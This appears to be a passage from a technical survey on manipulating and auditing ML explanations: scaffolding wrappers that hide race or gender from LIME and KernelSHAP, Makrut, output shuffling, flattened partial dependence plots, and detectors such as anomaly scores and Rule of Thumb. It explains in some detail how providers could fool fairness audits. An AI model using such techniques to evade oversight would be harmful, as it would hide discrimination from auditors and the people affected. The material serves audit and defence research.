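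The innocuous model for German Credit used loan payments as a percentage of income. For the other two data sets, Slack and colleagues added columns of random values as decoys. With one decoy, the innocuous model returned its value. With two decoys, it returned 1 when exactly one of them was 1.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja repeated these experiments. The table gives the percentage of test records on which the sensitive feature did not have the highest score, so higher percentages mean more successful deception. For LIME, the figures from the original experiments are based on a slightly stricter count, which includes only records on which a decoy had the highest score.

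| Data set | Decoys | LIME, original | LIME, repeat | KernelSHAP, original | KernelSHAP, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 57 |
| COMPAS | 2 | Nearly all | 90 | 67 | 67 |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | Nearly all | 100 | 71 | 79 |
| German Credit | 1 | 91 | 100 | 85 | 90 |

After the attack, LIME ranked the sensitive feature second or third only about as often as any irrelevant feature. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) report in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that the attack moved LIME's top score on COMPAS to a decoy for every record, whether the innocuous model used one decoy or two.

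The KernelSHAP results are less stable. On COMPAS with one decoy, the attack hid race on 84 percent of records in the original experiment and 57 percent in the repeat. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja got 78 percent when they ran much the same test again for another purpose. Some of the variation on German Credit may be chance, since its test set has only 100 people, but chance is a less likely explanation on COMPAS, where the test set has about 617. Slack and colleagues' code and the repeats also train a new random forest and draw new decoys each time, and neither paper reports how much this affects the results.

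The measure also favors the provider, because race counts as hidden even when it has the second-highest score. An auditor checking for illegal discrimination would not ignore race just because another feature ranked above it.

### Why two decoys can hide race less well

Slack and colleagues attribute the weaker results with two decoys to additivity, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single feature explains the prediction. The formula above shows how narrow the margin can become.

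In a hypothetical example, a table has seven ordinary features, including race, and the background is evenly balanced on race and on every decoy. The detector catches all mixtures. For one person, the biased model returns 1 and the innocuous model returns 0.

| | One decoy | Two decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Each decoy's score from the innocuous model | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Extra amount for every feature | 0.125 | 0.111 |
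| Each decoy's final score | −0.375 | −0.139 |
| Race's final score | 0.125 | 0.111 |

The decoys rank first in both cases if the auditor ignores the signs of the attributions. But with two decoys, the lead over race shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.03, so a few missed mixtures could move race into first place.

Adding a second decoy did not always lower the success rate. In Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's main replication, it raised the rate on COMPAS from 57 to 67 percent and lowered it on Communities and Crime only from 82 to 79 percent. In their other COMPAS test, it lowered the rate from 78 to 65 percent. Additivity makes a second decoy risky for the provider, but the experiments do not establish how large the effect usually is.

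### Real records that the detector gets wrong

The detector can also misclassify a real record as a query. The innocuous model then classifies that record, and fidelity falls if its output differs from the biased model's.

| Data set | LIME, original | LIME, repeat | KernelSHAP, original | KernelSHAP, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 99% | 91% | 91–93% |
| German Credit | 100% | 100% | 80% | 83% |
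| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% | 97–99% |

Carmichael and Scheirer ran the repeats here, and the ranges cover one and two decoys. Their results agree with the original on COMPAS and roughly on German Credit. For Communities and Crime, the KernelSHAP wrapper's fidelity was 75 percent in one experiment and at least 97 percent in the other. Carmichael and Scheirer used 20 cluster centres instead of ten, but it is unclear whether this explains the gap.

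These percentages overstate how often the biased model decided real cases, because a random decoy agrees with it about half the time by chance. A model that ignored race would still have a fidelity of about 50 percent on COMPAS, so a fidelity of 91 percent implies that the decoy decided about 18 percent of real cases. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja measured this share directly and got a similar result, with the biased model handling 80 to 82 percent of the COMPAS test records. By the same reasoning, a fidelity of 75 percent on Communities and Crime would mean that the decoy decided about half of the real cases.

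For those cases, a high score for the decoy is correct. The wrapped model has partly stopped discriminating, so the attack on KernelSHAP only partly meets the conditions for deception set out earlier. The fair test is to look only at records that the biased model really decided. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja did this on COMPAS while varying how sure the detector had to be that a record was real before it used the biased model:

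| Certainty required | Decided by race, one decoy | Of these, race ranked first | Decided by race, two decoys | Of these, race ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | 41% | 89% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 25% | 82% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 17% | 71% | 14% |

With one decoy and the usual certainty threshold of 0.5, KernelSHAP wrongly ranked another feature above race for three quarters of the defendants whom the model had judged by race alone. The provider can hide race better by raising the threshold, but the biased model then decides fewer cases. This tradeoff was minimal with LIME and one decoy, where race never ranked first at any threshold and the biased model still decided 95 percent of cases at 0.7.

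### How accurate the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues also trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and recorded how often race still ranked first in the explanations. They measured quality by F1 score for identifying artificial records.

LIME kept ranking race first until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.8, after which the attack succeeded almost completely. With KernelSHAP, race began to lose first place at an F1 score of about 0.45, but the decline was gradual and only a very accurate detector hid race entirely. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test and found turning points at about 0.75 for LIME and 0.5 for KernelSHAP. The repeat mostly used the original code, so its near-identical results show that the experiment can be reproduced but do not independently confirm the findings.

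The difference makes sense given how the two explainers work. LIME fits a single linear model to many noisy copies of the input. Race remains the best predictor of the outputs as long as the biased model classifies enough of these copies. Once the innocuous model classifies most of them, the decoy becomes the best predictor. In KernelSHAP, each detected mixture moves some credit away from race, as in the three-feature example, so even a poor detector partly hides race, but hiding it completely is hard.

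The exact thresholds should not be carried over to other data, because the F1 score depends on the share of test records that are artificial. If half are, a detector that labels every record artificial scores 0.67, even though it is useless to the provider.

### Changing the explainer or its settings

An auditor can choose an explainer that the provider did not expect. Wrappers built for LIME failed against KernelSHAP. Their detectors had learned to recognise noise, so they presumably classified many of KernelSHAP's mixtures as real records and passed them to the biased model. Wrappers built for KernelSHAP had mixed success against LIME.

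Changing an explainer's settings helped much less. On COMPAS, Slack and colleagues varied how quickly LIME reduces a copy's weight with distance from the original, and tried another distance measure. Neither change made the attack less effective. A detector trained with 10 cluster centres also worked when the auditor's KernelSHAP used 5 or 15. A background of zeros made the attack more effective.

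Chauhan and colleagues tried to exploit the differences between the two explainers by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its KernelSHAP score. The product kept identifying race until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then got worse more gradually than LIME did. But each detector in this test was built for only one explainer. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a detector built for the combination, which a provider could train on queries from both explainers.

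Another explainer, IME, held up better even when the detector had been trained on its queries. It estimates Shapley values by averaging over random orderings of the features, without KernelSHAP's regression, and fills in features from training records instead of cluster centres. When Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attacked it on COMPAS, race still ranked first for 77 percent of records with one decoy and 94 percent with two. On German Credit, gender ranked first for 67 percent. But on Communities and Crime with one decoy, the sensitive feature ranked first for only 7.5 percent, probably because the features there are so strongly related that even IME's mixed records are easy to recognise.

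Auditors can respond to scaffolding by using more realistic queries, and Sarpong and Commey recommend keeping queries on the data manifold. Auditors can also look for signs of the wrapper itself. But a provider can deceive some output-only explainers without any query detector.

### Biased models that use one feature

The biased models in all of these experiments based their predictions on the sensitive feature alone, so a wrapper with perfect fidelity must still use that feature.

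But few providers would want such a model. In the COMPAS data, 81.4 percent of defendants are labeled "high risk". The biased model gives that label only to the 51.4 percent who are African American, so it must be wrong about at least 30 percent of defendants. Calling everyone high risk would be more accurate. A basic performance test could rule out this model before anyone asked for an explanation.

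A more realistic lender would use income, credit history and other legitimate features, then make the decision somewhat harsher for women. Its innocuous model could be the same model without the harsher treatment, so the two would agree about most applicants. Real applications that the detector misclassified as queries would then usually get the same decision, which would raise fidelity. There would also usually be little mismatch between the models for additivity to spread over the features. The published figures may therefore understate how well such a wrapper could work against KernelSHAP.

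The mismatch would remain for the women the lender refused because of their gender, since these are the applicants on whom the two models disagree. With 20 features, full detection and a background on which the models agree, gender's score for such a woman would be about −0.05 if the innocuous model does not use gender. Every other feature's score would shift by the same amount. An auditor who did not know what the innocuous model would have decided could hardly tell this shift from the other features' ordinary scores.

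The choice of innocuous model also affects whether an auditor would believe the explanations. In two of the three data sets, they pointed to a column of random numbers, which no court or police department could defend as a reason for a decision. The German Credit experiment is more convincing because its decoy was the size of the loan payments relative to income, which a lender might reasonably consider. Slack and colleagues note that any existing feature can serve as the decoy, but they tried this only on German Credit.

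## Experiments that deceive output-only explainers without a query detector

Anyone who inspects a scaffolding can see its second model and its switch. Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, avoided this by changing the weights of a single network. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and reorder its scores afterwards. Retraining can hide existing discrimination without changing the model's decisions, whereas reordering changes which applicants are approved and so creates new discrimination.

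### Training one network to mislead LIME

Makrut, an attack by Hegde and colleagues, targets LIME. One version makes the attributions uninformative for every input. Another hides the features that determined the prediction. A third works like the backdoors described earlier, producing a false attribution the attacker chose only when the input contains a trigger.

Training against LIME does not require second derivatives, as training against a gradient map does, because LIME's scores come from a regression. Without LIME's penalty for complicated fits, they are

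$$\beta=(Z^\top W Z)^{-1}Z^\top W p$$

Each row of $Z$ records how LIME altered one copy of the input, $W$ holds the closeness weights, and $p$ holds the model's outputs. For a given set of copies, only $p$ depends on the model, so every score is a weighted sum of the model's outputs. A provider can therefore train the network on altered copies, using ordinary first derivatives, until its outputs produce the scores the provider wants.

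Makrut exploits the difference between soft labels, which are the model's probabilities, and hard labels, which are the classes it finally chooses. LIME usually fits the probabilities, but a decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. The lender could use this freedom as follows:

| Applicant | Probability of being a good customer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Man, good credit history | 0.99 | Approve |
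| Man, poor credit history | 0.51 | Approve |
| Woman, good credit history | 0.49 | Refuse |
| Woman, poor credit history | 0.49 | Refuse |

Suppose that 69 percent of LIME's copies are men, as in German Credit, and that half of each gender have a good credit history. If we ignore the closeness weights, LIME scores credit history at 0.33 and gender at only 0.26. Yet gender alone decides every case, including the artificial ones, so the model has perfect fidelity to the gender-only rule, and LIME's ranking hides this existing discrimination.

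If the auditor fitted LIME to the decisions instead, gender would score 1 and credit history 0. KernelSHAP would also do better on the probabilities, at least for the women. With a background in the same proportions, a refused woman with a good credit history gets −0.26 for gender and 0.08 for credit history. A woman with a poor history gets −0.10 for gender and −0.08 for credit history.

Hard labels only partly solve the problem. If hiding parts of a photograph never changes the predicted class, LIME gives every part a score of zero. A network that recognises LIME's altered copies can also give them false hard labels, as a scaffolding attack does.

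Hegde and colleagues conclude that users must not rely on output-only explanations even when they can verify that the answers come from the model in question. Makrut supports this conclusion for LIME. The argument is less direct for KernelSHAP, because its additive rule ties the scores to the model's real prediction.

### Reordering the scores of a pool of applicants

In *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, Yuan and Dasgupta (2024) considered a broker who hosts someone else's model without access to its training data or internals. The model scores a pool of applicants without using gender. The broker then sorts the scores and reassigns them to the applicants according to gender.

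They proposed three ways to do this. Swapping goes down the ranking once and exchanges the scores of any woman and the man directly below her. Dominance gives the highest scores to the men and the rest to the women, keeping the order within each group. Mixing assigns the scores from highest to lowest. With probability $p$, the next score goes to the remaining man with the highest original score, and otherwise it goes to the remaining candidate of either gender with the highest original score.

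In this small pool, the lender approves anyone with a score above 0.65:

| Applicant | Original score | After Swapping | After Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clara | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| David | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Both methods take a loan from Clara and give it to David. Swapping can be more severe than it looks here. If the best applicant is a woman and everyone below her is a man, she changes places with each of them in turn and ends up last.

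The reordering depends entirely on gender. If Anna changed her recorded gender and the lender ran the whole pool again with Dominance, her score would rise from 0.7 to 0.9. The original model did not discriminate directly, so the broker has created the discrimination. The attack changes the original predictions, so it fails the first condition for deception set out earlier. It is deceptive in another sense, because the attributions misrepresent how the whole system treats applicants.

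To hide an existing bias with the same method, a lender would have to split its biased ranking into a gender-neutral score and a reordering step. Yuan and Dasgupta note that Dominance with a threshold resembles the biased classifiers of Slack and colleagues. But Dominance approves every man and no woman only if the number of approvals equals the number of men in the pool.

### Why exact Shapley values miss the reordering

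To compute gender's Shapley value for Anna, the explainer compares the average output for a pool with mixed genders to the average for the same pool with everyone recorded as a woman. In the mixed pool, the broker moves scores between people, but the average stays at 0.75. In the all-female pool, the broker has nothing to reorder, and the average is again 0.75. The two averages are equal whichever other features the explainer has already fixed, so gender's Shapley value is exactly zero.

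This proof relies on an unusual property of the system, that Anna's score depends on who else is in the pool. When the explainer has fixed all of her features, the pool consists of identical copies of Anna, and the output is her original 0.9. The Shapley values therefore add up to 0.9 minus the average. They correctly explain the score she would have received without competitors, but under Dominance she received 0.7.

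If the scores have to add up to what she received, the missing 0.2 must go somewhere. Yuan and Dasgupta show that linear SHAP, a shortcut for linear models that treats features as independent, assigns all of it to the protected feature:

$$\phi_{\text{gender}}=f'(x)-f(x)$$

Here $f$ is the original score and $f'$ is the score after reordering. Under Dominance, gender's score is −0.2 for Anna, 0.1 for Ben, −0.1 for Clara and 0.2 for David. These scores exactly match the points each person lost or gained.

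Yuan and Dasgupta find it counterintuitive that a more accurate calculation of Shapley values is more vulnerable to Swapping. This happens because their definition of the exact values leaves out the competition between applicants. If software sends queries for several combinations of features in one call, the broker's code would move scores between those combinations and change their averages, which could explain some of the traces that practical versions of SHAP detected.

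### The traces it leaves

Yuan and Dasgupta tested LIME and linear SHAP, the default explainer in the SHAP software package. They left KernelSHAP to future work. One experiment used records of 500 graduate school applicants and a base score that weighted two test results and a university rating equally. Research experience replaced gender as the protected feature.

After a single pass of Swapping, SHAP and LIME attributed almost no importance to research experience, although linear SHAP detected it. Stronger attacks showed up more in the attributions, especially LIME's. With Mixing, SHAP and linear SHAP ranked research experience lowest of the four features as long as $p$ was below 0.7.

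In Yuan and Dasgupta's Mixing algorithm with $p=0.5$, a coin flip determines whether to favour one group or pick the better candidate, so the favoured group still has an advantage. Yuan and Dasgupta nevertheless describe this setting as unbiased and treat LIME's near-zero score as a sign of stability. The substantial scores from SHAP and linear SHAP may be right and LIME's score wrong.

They also repeated the German Credit experiment of Slack and colleagues, using Dominance instead of a scaffolding. The base score used only loan payments as a percentage of income. The table shows how often gender ranked first, second or third by SHAP score.

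| Part of the ranking reordered | Gender first | Gender second | Gender third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 67.1% | 7.4% | 13.4% |
| Top 15 percent | 1.7% | 25.8% | 13.7% |

When the broker reordered everyone, an auditor could hardly have missed gender. However, the fall from 67.1 to 1.7 percent overstates how well the narrower attack deceived SHAP, because the other 85 percent of applicants kept their original scores and a low attribution to gender is accurate for them. Even if all the cases where SHAP ranked gender first were in the top 15 percent, they would make up only about one in nine applicants there. SHAP therefore probably missed many of those affected, but the published figures don't show how many. The narrower attack is still useful to a broker when only the highest-ranked applicants get anything.

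Comparing outcomes reveals the manipulation better than attributions do here. In an experiment on 520 patient records, Yuan and Dasgupta reordered a diabetes model's predictions by sex, or by sex and age. A hypothetical auditor would reject a model if a protected feature ranked in SHAP's top ten or scored above 0.05. This auditor would have rejected only the strongest combination, which used Dominance on the top half of the ranking and Mixing on the bottom half, although every group fairness measure got worse. Three attacks also passed an assumed outcome check, which tolerated a drop of up to 0.5. On a measure such as the difference in approval rates, that would let the gap between men and women widen by 50 percentage points.

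The attack also needs several applicants in the same call. If an auditor submits one record at a time, the broker cannot exchange scores unless its code remembers earlier queries. Without that memory, the auditor would get clean attributions for the original model, which do not describe the system in use. Submitting the same person both alone and in a pool could reveal the difference, but Yuan and Dasgupta point out that this inconsistency is less suspicious in a system meant to rank applicants against one another.

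### Repeated random swaps

In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) tried to make the manipulation harder to detect by using many small changes, an approach they call targeted identity re-association attacks. Their simpler method is a randomised version of Swapping. When someone from the disadvantaged group ranks directly above someone from the advantaged group, the method swaps their scores with a set probability, and it repeats this over several passes. A second method can swap people a few ranks apart.

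Both methods use the protected feature and always move the disadvantaged group down. Khan and Khan nevertheless claim that their attacks push fairness measures towards ideal values. Whether this happens depends on which group starts ahead. The table shows the simpler method with a swap probability of 0.25. In both data sets, the method moves women down. The difference is the women's rate of positive predictions minus the men's, and the ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's. Equal odds averages the differences in true and false positive rates, and its ideal value is 0.

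| Data and model | Passes | Difference | Ratio | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | None | 0.47 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| | 5 | 0.04 | 1.08 | −0.23 |
| | 10 | −0.01 | 0.99 | −0.26 |
| German Credit, neural network | None | −0.06 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| | 5 | −0.05 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| | 10 | −0.12 | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In the diabetes data, the model predicted the disease far more often for women, so moving them down nearly closed the gap in predictions between the groups. It also made equal odds much worse, meaning that the errors became less equal between the groups.

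On German Credit, the neural network already approved women at a lower rate than men, and five of the six settings that Khan and Khan tried widened the gap. Logistic regression initially approved women at a higher rate than men, and the attacks narrowed that gap.

The German Credit figures for the neural network also look inconsistent. A difference of −0.06 and a ratio of 0.90 imply that the original network approved about 60 percent of men and 54 percent of women. The figures after five passes imply about 83 and 78 percent. Exchanging scores cannot raise the approval rate of both groups, and rounding error is too small to explain the change. The rows probably come from differently trained networks or different thresholds.

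The evidence on SHAP is weaker than the claim that the attacks leave "effectively zero" attribution. Khan and Khan show SHAP results only for the diabetes data. They write that they applied SHAP to the "manipulated outputs", but a finished list of scores is not enough, because SHAP needs the system's outputs for new, artificial records. They do not make clear whether each of those records went through the reordering step. If the explainer queried only the original model, a score of zero would not show that SHAP failed to detect the reordering, because the reordering would not have affected the outputs SHAP used.

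Khan and Khan mention another possible attacker, someone who controls the logs or reports that auditors see. This attacker could leave the real decisions unchanged and give the auditor reordered scores. That would hide existing discrimination instead of creating more, but it would falsify the audit's evidence rather than manipulate the model. An auditor could expose it by comparing the reported scores with the decisions applicants received.

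### Flattening partial dependence plots

Auditors also use summaries over a whole data set, such as the partial dependence plots mentioned earlier. To draw the point for age 20, the software sets everyone's age to 20, leaves all other features alone and averages the predictions:

$$PD_j(v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(v,\,x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)$$

Computing a partial dependence plot creates the same kind of impossible record that KernelSHAP does, such as a 20-year-old who got a driving licence at 35. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) used those records to flatten the plots and hide existing discrimination, while leaving most predictions on real data unchanged.

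Their main method does contain a query detector, so it is really a scaffolding. They trained it to tell real records from records whose features they had drawn independently from each feature's range. When the detector flags a record, the system returns a compensating value calculated to bring the average to the desired level:

$$\gamma=\frac{\text{target}-(1-\lambda)\rho}{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of altered records that the detector flags, and $\rho$ is the average prediction for the others. Suppose an insurer's model predicts 0.20 claims a year for the unflagged records at age 20, and the insurer wants the plot to show 0.12. If the detector flags half the records, the compensating value is 0.04. If it flags only a tenth, the value would have to be −0.6, and a negative number of claims would reveal the manipulation. So the method works best when the feature is closely related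 to other features.

Xin and colleagues tested this on French car insurance policies, with a model that predicted claims from 14 features. The driver's age was strongly correlated with another feature (0.92). They flattened the plots for age and vehicle value in the same system, and those for age and race in COMPAS, where the strongest correlation with age was only −0.58. A simulation with six features showed that many weak correlations together can be enough to flatten a plot.

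They report that the system kept almost all of the original predictions, although, as with other scaffoldings, better control over the explanation generally means keeping fewer of them. They measured success by how close the plot came to a flat line, not by whether it would deceive a person looking at it.

These plots matter in practice because the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, in its guidelines, expects insurers to supply interpretability plots for tree-based pricing models. Xin and colleagues also mention that the insurer could remove the switch by retraining its model on the flagged records, using the compensating values as the correct answers. This would leave a single model, like Makrut, but with less precise control over the predictions and the plots.

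## Experiments that try to detect manipulated models

Researchers have checked image classifiers by adding noise to the weights, removing pixels, and projecting gradients onto directions tangent to the data manifold. An auditor of a lending model often has less access, and may see only the model's answers to her queries, the provider's explanations, or a record of past decisions.

### Comparing answers to artificial and real inputs

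Carmichael and Scheirer designed a test for scaffolding in which the auditor can query the model but sees only its final decisions, without probabilities. LIME and KernelSHAP always send artificial queries, so an artificial query alone is not suspicious. The test therefore uses a conditional anomaly detector to look for outputs that are unusual for their inputs, since these mismatches reveal a wrapper.

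The auditor first sends the model a collection of real records and stores its decisions. For each later query, the detector finds the 15 most similar real records and checks which of them got the same decision as the query. It then computes

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the neighbours with the same decision and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to those with a different one. The score is 1 if all the neighbours got the same decision and 0 if none did. For example, suppose LIME alters a refused woman's application and the wrapper's innocuous model approves the copy because its loan payments are low. If the lender refused the real applicants who most resemble the copy, the approval gets a low score.

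The distance to a group of neighbours can mean the distance to its nearest member, its farthest member or something in between. In their main experiments, Carmichael and Scheirer used the farthest member, which can give odd results. Suppose a query has three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3:

| Neighbours with the same decision | Score using the farthest | Score using the nearest |
|---|---|---|
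| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Those at 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Only the one at 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

With the farthest neighbour, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.75 when a second neighbour does not match the model's answer. Carmichael and Scheirer compared settings on Communities and Crime and found that the nearest neighbour worked best, though the differences were small.

To test a model for scaffolding, the auditor holds back a tenth of her records and uses the explainer to make altered copies of them. She then scores the model's outputs on both sets and measures the area between the two cumulative distributions of scores, which is essentially the average score of the real records minus that of the copies. A large positive result suggests that a different model produced the outputs for the copies.

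| Data set | Explainer | No wrapper | Wrapper, one decoy | Wrapper, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS | KernelSHAP | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 | not tested |
| German Credit | KernelSHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

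For each explainer, every wrapped model scored higher than every unwrapped one. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that the test detects all ten attacks with no false alarms. But they chose the threshold after seeing these scores, and a sample of ten attacks and six unwrapped comparisons is too small to estimate a detection rate.

With KernelSHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the two groups. With LIME, the threshold must be between 0.11 and 0.12. Scores typically varied by about 0.01 between repeated runs, so a model could fall on the wrong side of the LIME threshold by chance. LIME's range is narrow because its copies are so unrealistic that even an unwrapped model's outputs on them look unusual.

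A separate threshold for each data set would leave a wider margin between honest and manipulated models, especially on COMPAS. However, an auditor with one suspicious model does not know what an honest model would score on the same data. She could train honest models to find out, but they would have to be realistic. The models in these experiments followed simple rules, and a more complex honest model might behave erratically on artificial inputs and fail the test.

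### What the test requires

The auditor needs realistic records that the provider did not use for training, and these can be expensive to collect. She may not need many, since on COMPAS the detector worked almost as well with a tenth of the data.

The test also needs far fewer queries than the explanations do. Carmichael and Scheirer had LIME make 5,000 copies of each record, so explaining the roughly 617 COMPAS test records takes about three million queries. The test result became stable after about 1,000 queries. They still warn that queries can cost money and recommend sending them slowly to avoid making the provider suspicious.

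The test works only if the innocuous model's answers differ from the biased model's. A random innocuous model disagrees with the biased one on about half of all queries, but in the more realistic wrapper described earlier, the two would usually agree. If they disagreed on only a tenth of queries, the wrapper's effect on the score might shrink to about a fifth of its size, from 0.22 to about 0.04 on COMPAS with KernelSHAP, and from 0.03 to less than 0.01 on Communities and Crime with LIME. The effect on Communities and Crime would then be too small to distinguish from chance.

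Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a provider who manipulates explanations only occasionally. Because the test averages over many people, a wrapper that manipulates the explanations for only a few of them would hardly change the result. An auditor could run the test separately on the group she is worried about, such as women who were refused, but she would then have fewer records.

### Recovering the true attribution

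An auditor who detects a wrapper still does not know which feature it hides. To recover the true attribution, Carmichael and Scheirer discard altered copies whose answers score below 0.75. They generate replacements until they have enough copies, then run the explainer on those.

The measure of success was the rank correlation between the features a model uses and the features the explainer scores highly. This correlation is low even for an unwrapped model, because the model uses only one of many features.

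| Data set and explainer | No wrapper | Wrapper | Wrapper, after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME, two decoys | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| German Credit, KernelSHAP, one decoy | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME, one decoy | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Communities and Crime, KernelSHAP, two decoys | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

On COMPAS, race became prominent again in the explanations. But on Communities and Crime with LIME and one decoy, discarding copies moved race into second place more often but did not restore it to first. The auditor would know that something was wrong but would still see a misleading explanation. The last row is also puzzling because the correlation after discarding is much higher than it was without a wrapper, so the procedure did more than undo the manipulation.

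Carmichael and Scheirer also report that the recovered scores are very close to those for an unwrapped model. They measure closeness by the squared difference averaged over all features, which is weak evidence when a table has many features. If a wrapper moved a score of 0.42 from race to a decoy in a table with 100 features, the average squared difference would be only about 0.004, which rounds to zero at two decimals.

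### Looking for deception in the explanations

An auditor who cannot query the model may receive only decisions and the provider's explanations of them. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos tried to detect deception from this information. They classified film reviews as positive or negative and scientific abstracts into seven fields, and explained the decisions with Grad-CAM, which scored each word.

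They then altered the scores without changing the classifier. Because this tampers with the explanations and not the model, the results may not carry over to models trained to deceive. One alteration set the scores of certain words to zero, and the other added noise by multiplying each score by a random factor between $1-k$ and $1+k$. In a third kind of deception, they reported the wrong decision with a matching explanation.

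Schneider and colleagues' first method trains a detector, a convolutional network, on labeled examples to tell truthful cases from deceptive ones. The detector receives the text, the word scores and the reported decision. When the alterations were very small, its accuracy rarely exceeded 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. Once the alterations passed a certain strength, accuracy exceeded 90 percent for every kind of deception. Accuracy fell as they mislabeled more of the training examples, but often stayed above chance even with 32 percent mislabeled.

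Labelling the explanations is the main difficulty. To label one as truthful, someone has to know the subject, the classifier and the explainer, and an auditor who already knew all this might not need the detector. The detectors also seem to have been trained and tested on the same kinds of alteration, so the results provide little evidence of how well they would recognise a new kind.

Schneider and colleagues therefore also tried two methods that need no labels. Both start by training 35 reference models to reproduce the reported decisions. One method compares the provider's explanations with the reference models' average explanation, and flags them if they differ from this average much more than the reference models' own explanations do. The other checks how well a new classifier can predict the decisions from the explanations.

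The first method was much better at finding omitted words and reliably detected even small omissions. On film reviews, both methods reliably detected noise when $k$ was 0.8, meaning that each score was multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8, but they missed some cases when the noise was weaker. On abstracts, the noise had to be somewhat stronger for them to detect it reliably.

To see why weak noise is hard to detect, let $a$ be a word's true score and $m$ its average score among the reference models. After the noise, the expected squared difference between the reported score and the average is

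$$(a-m)^2+\frac{k^2}{3}\,a^2$$

The first term is present even without deception, because honest models trained on the same decisions give different explanations. Only the second term comes from the noise, and for $k=0.8$ it is about $0.21a^2$. The noise therefore becomes hard to notice if honest models typically differ by about half of the score or more.

Omitting a word whose true and average scores are both $m$ adds $m^2$, so omitting one word with a score of 2 adds twice as much as omitting two words with a score of 1 each. This is bad for a lender, which has one important feature to hide.

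The auditor can reduce the natural variation by making her reference models similar to the provider's model. Detection was easier when the models differed only in training data than when they also differed in architecture. So although the methods without labels require less knowledge of the subject, they work better when the auditor knows about the provider's model.

The same idea might expose a manipulated model. Reference models trained on the lender's real decisions would learn to use gender but would not contain the lender's wrapper or its false gradients, so their explanations would give gender a high score while the lender's explanations would not. Schneider and colleagues did not test this.

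### Explaining decisions the model has already made

Scaffolding attacks depend on distinguishing an explainer's queries from real inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer describe three explainers that send more realistic queries, and all three weaken the attack. The explainer in *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) needs only the decisions that a model has already made on real inputs, so it sends no artificial queries that the attack could detect.

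Rule of Thumb fits one additive model to all the decisions:

$$C(x)\approx F\Big(G+\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)\Big)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the decision, $G$ is a constant, and $F$ turns the sum into a probability. Training repeatedly leaves out random features, so the model learns to make the best estimate it can from any subset $J$. The attribution of feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$, which measures how much knowing that feature's value should change one's guess about the decision.

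Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the wrappers of Slack and colleagues and compared Rule of Thumb with LIME and KernelSHAP. The table shows the percentage of records on which the sensitive feature ranked first.

| Data set | Decoys | LIME | Rule of Thumb, same wrapper | KernelSHAP | Rule of Thumb, same wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| COMPAS | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1.9 | 100 |
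| COMPAS | 2 | 0.3 | 100 | 35.0 | 100 |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 0 | 89.5 | 4.0 | 90.5 |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | 0 | 91.0 | 1.0 | 90.0 |

Rule of Thumb never ranked a decoy first. On about a tenth of the Communities and Crime records, it ranked some other feature first, perhaps because so many of that dataset's features are related to race. On COMPAS with one decoy, the wrapper hid race from KernelSHAP on 98 percent of records, more than in any of the earlier experiments.

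Recovering the sensitive feature was easy here because the biased models used nothing else. In German Credit, a table of decisions by gender would show that the lender approved almost every man and almost no woman. The experiment does not show how well Rule of Thumb would detect a smaller penalty for women in a model that also uses income and credit history.

Rule of Thumb can also give a substantial score to a feature the model doesn't rely on. Suppose an honest lender decides only by occupation, and 90 percent of men but 10 percent of women have an approved occupation. With equal numbers of men and women, gender alone predicts 90 percent of the decisions correctly. Because its training sometimes leaves out occupation, Rule of Thumb would give gender a substantial score, even though changing an applicant's gender would never change a decision.

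### What disagreement between explainers shows

When a wrapper deceives KernelSHAP, KernelSHAP gives gender a low score and Rule of Thumb gives it a high one. The occupation model produces the same disagreement without any manipulation. The auditor can tell the two cases apart by comparing real decisions on men and women with the same occupation. These decisions differ if the lender decides by gender, but not if it uses the occupation model.

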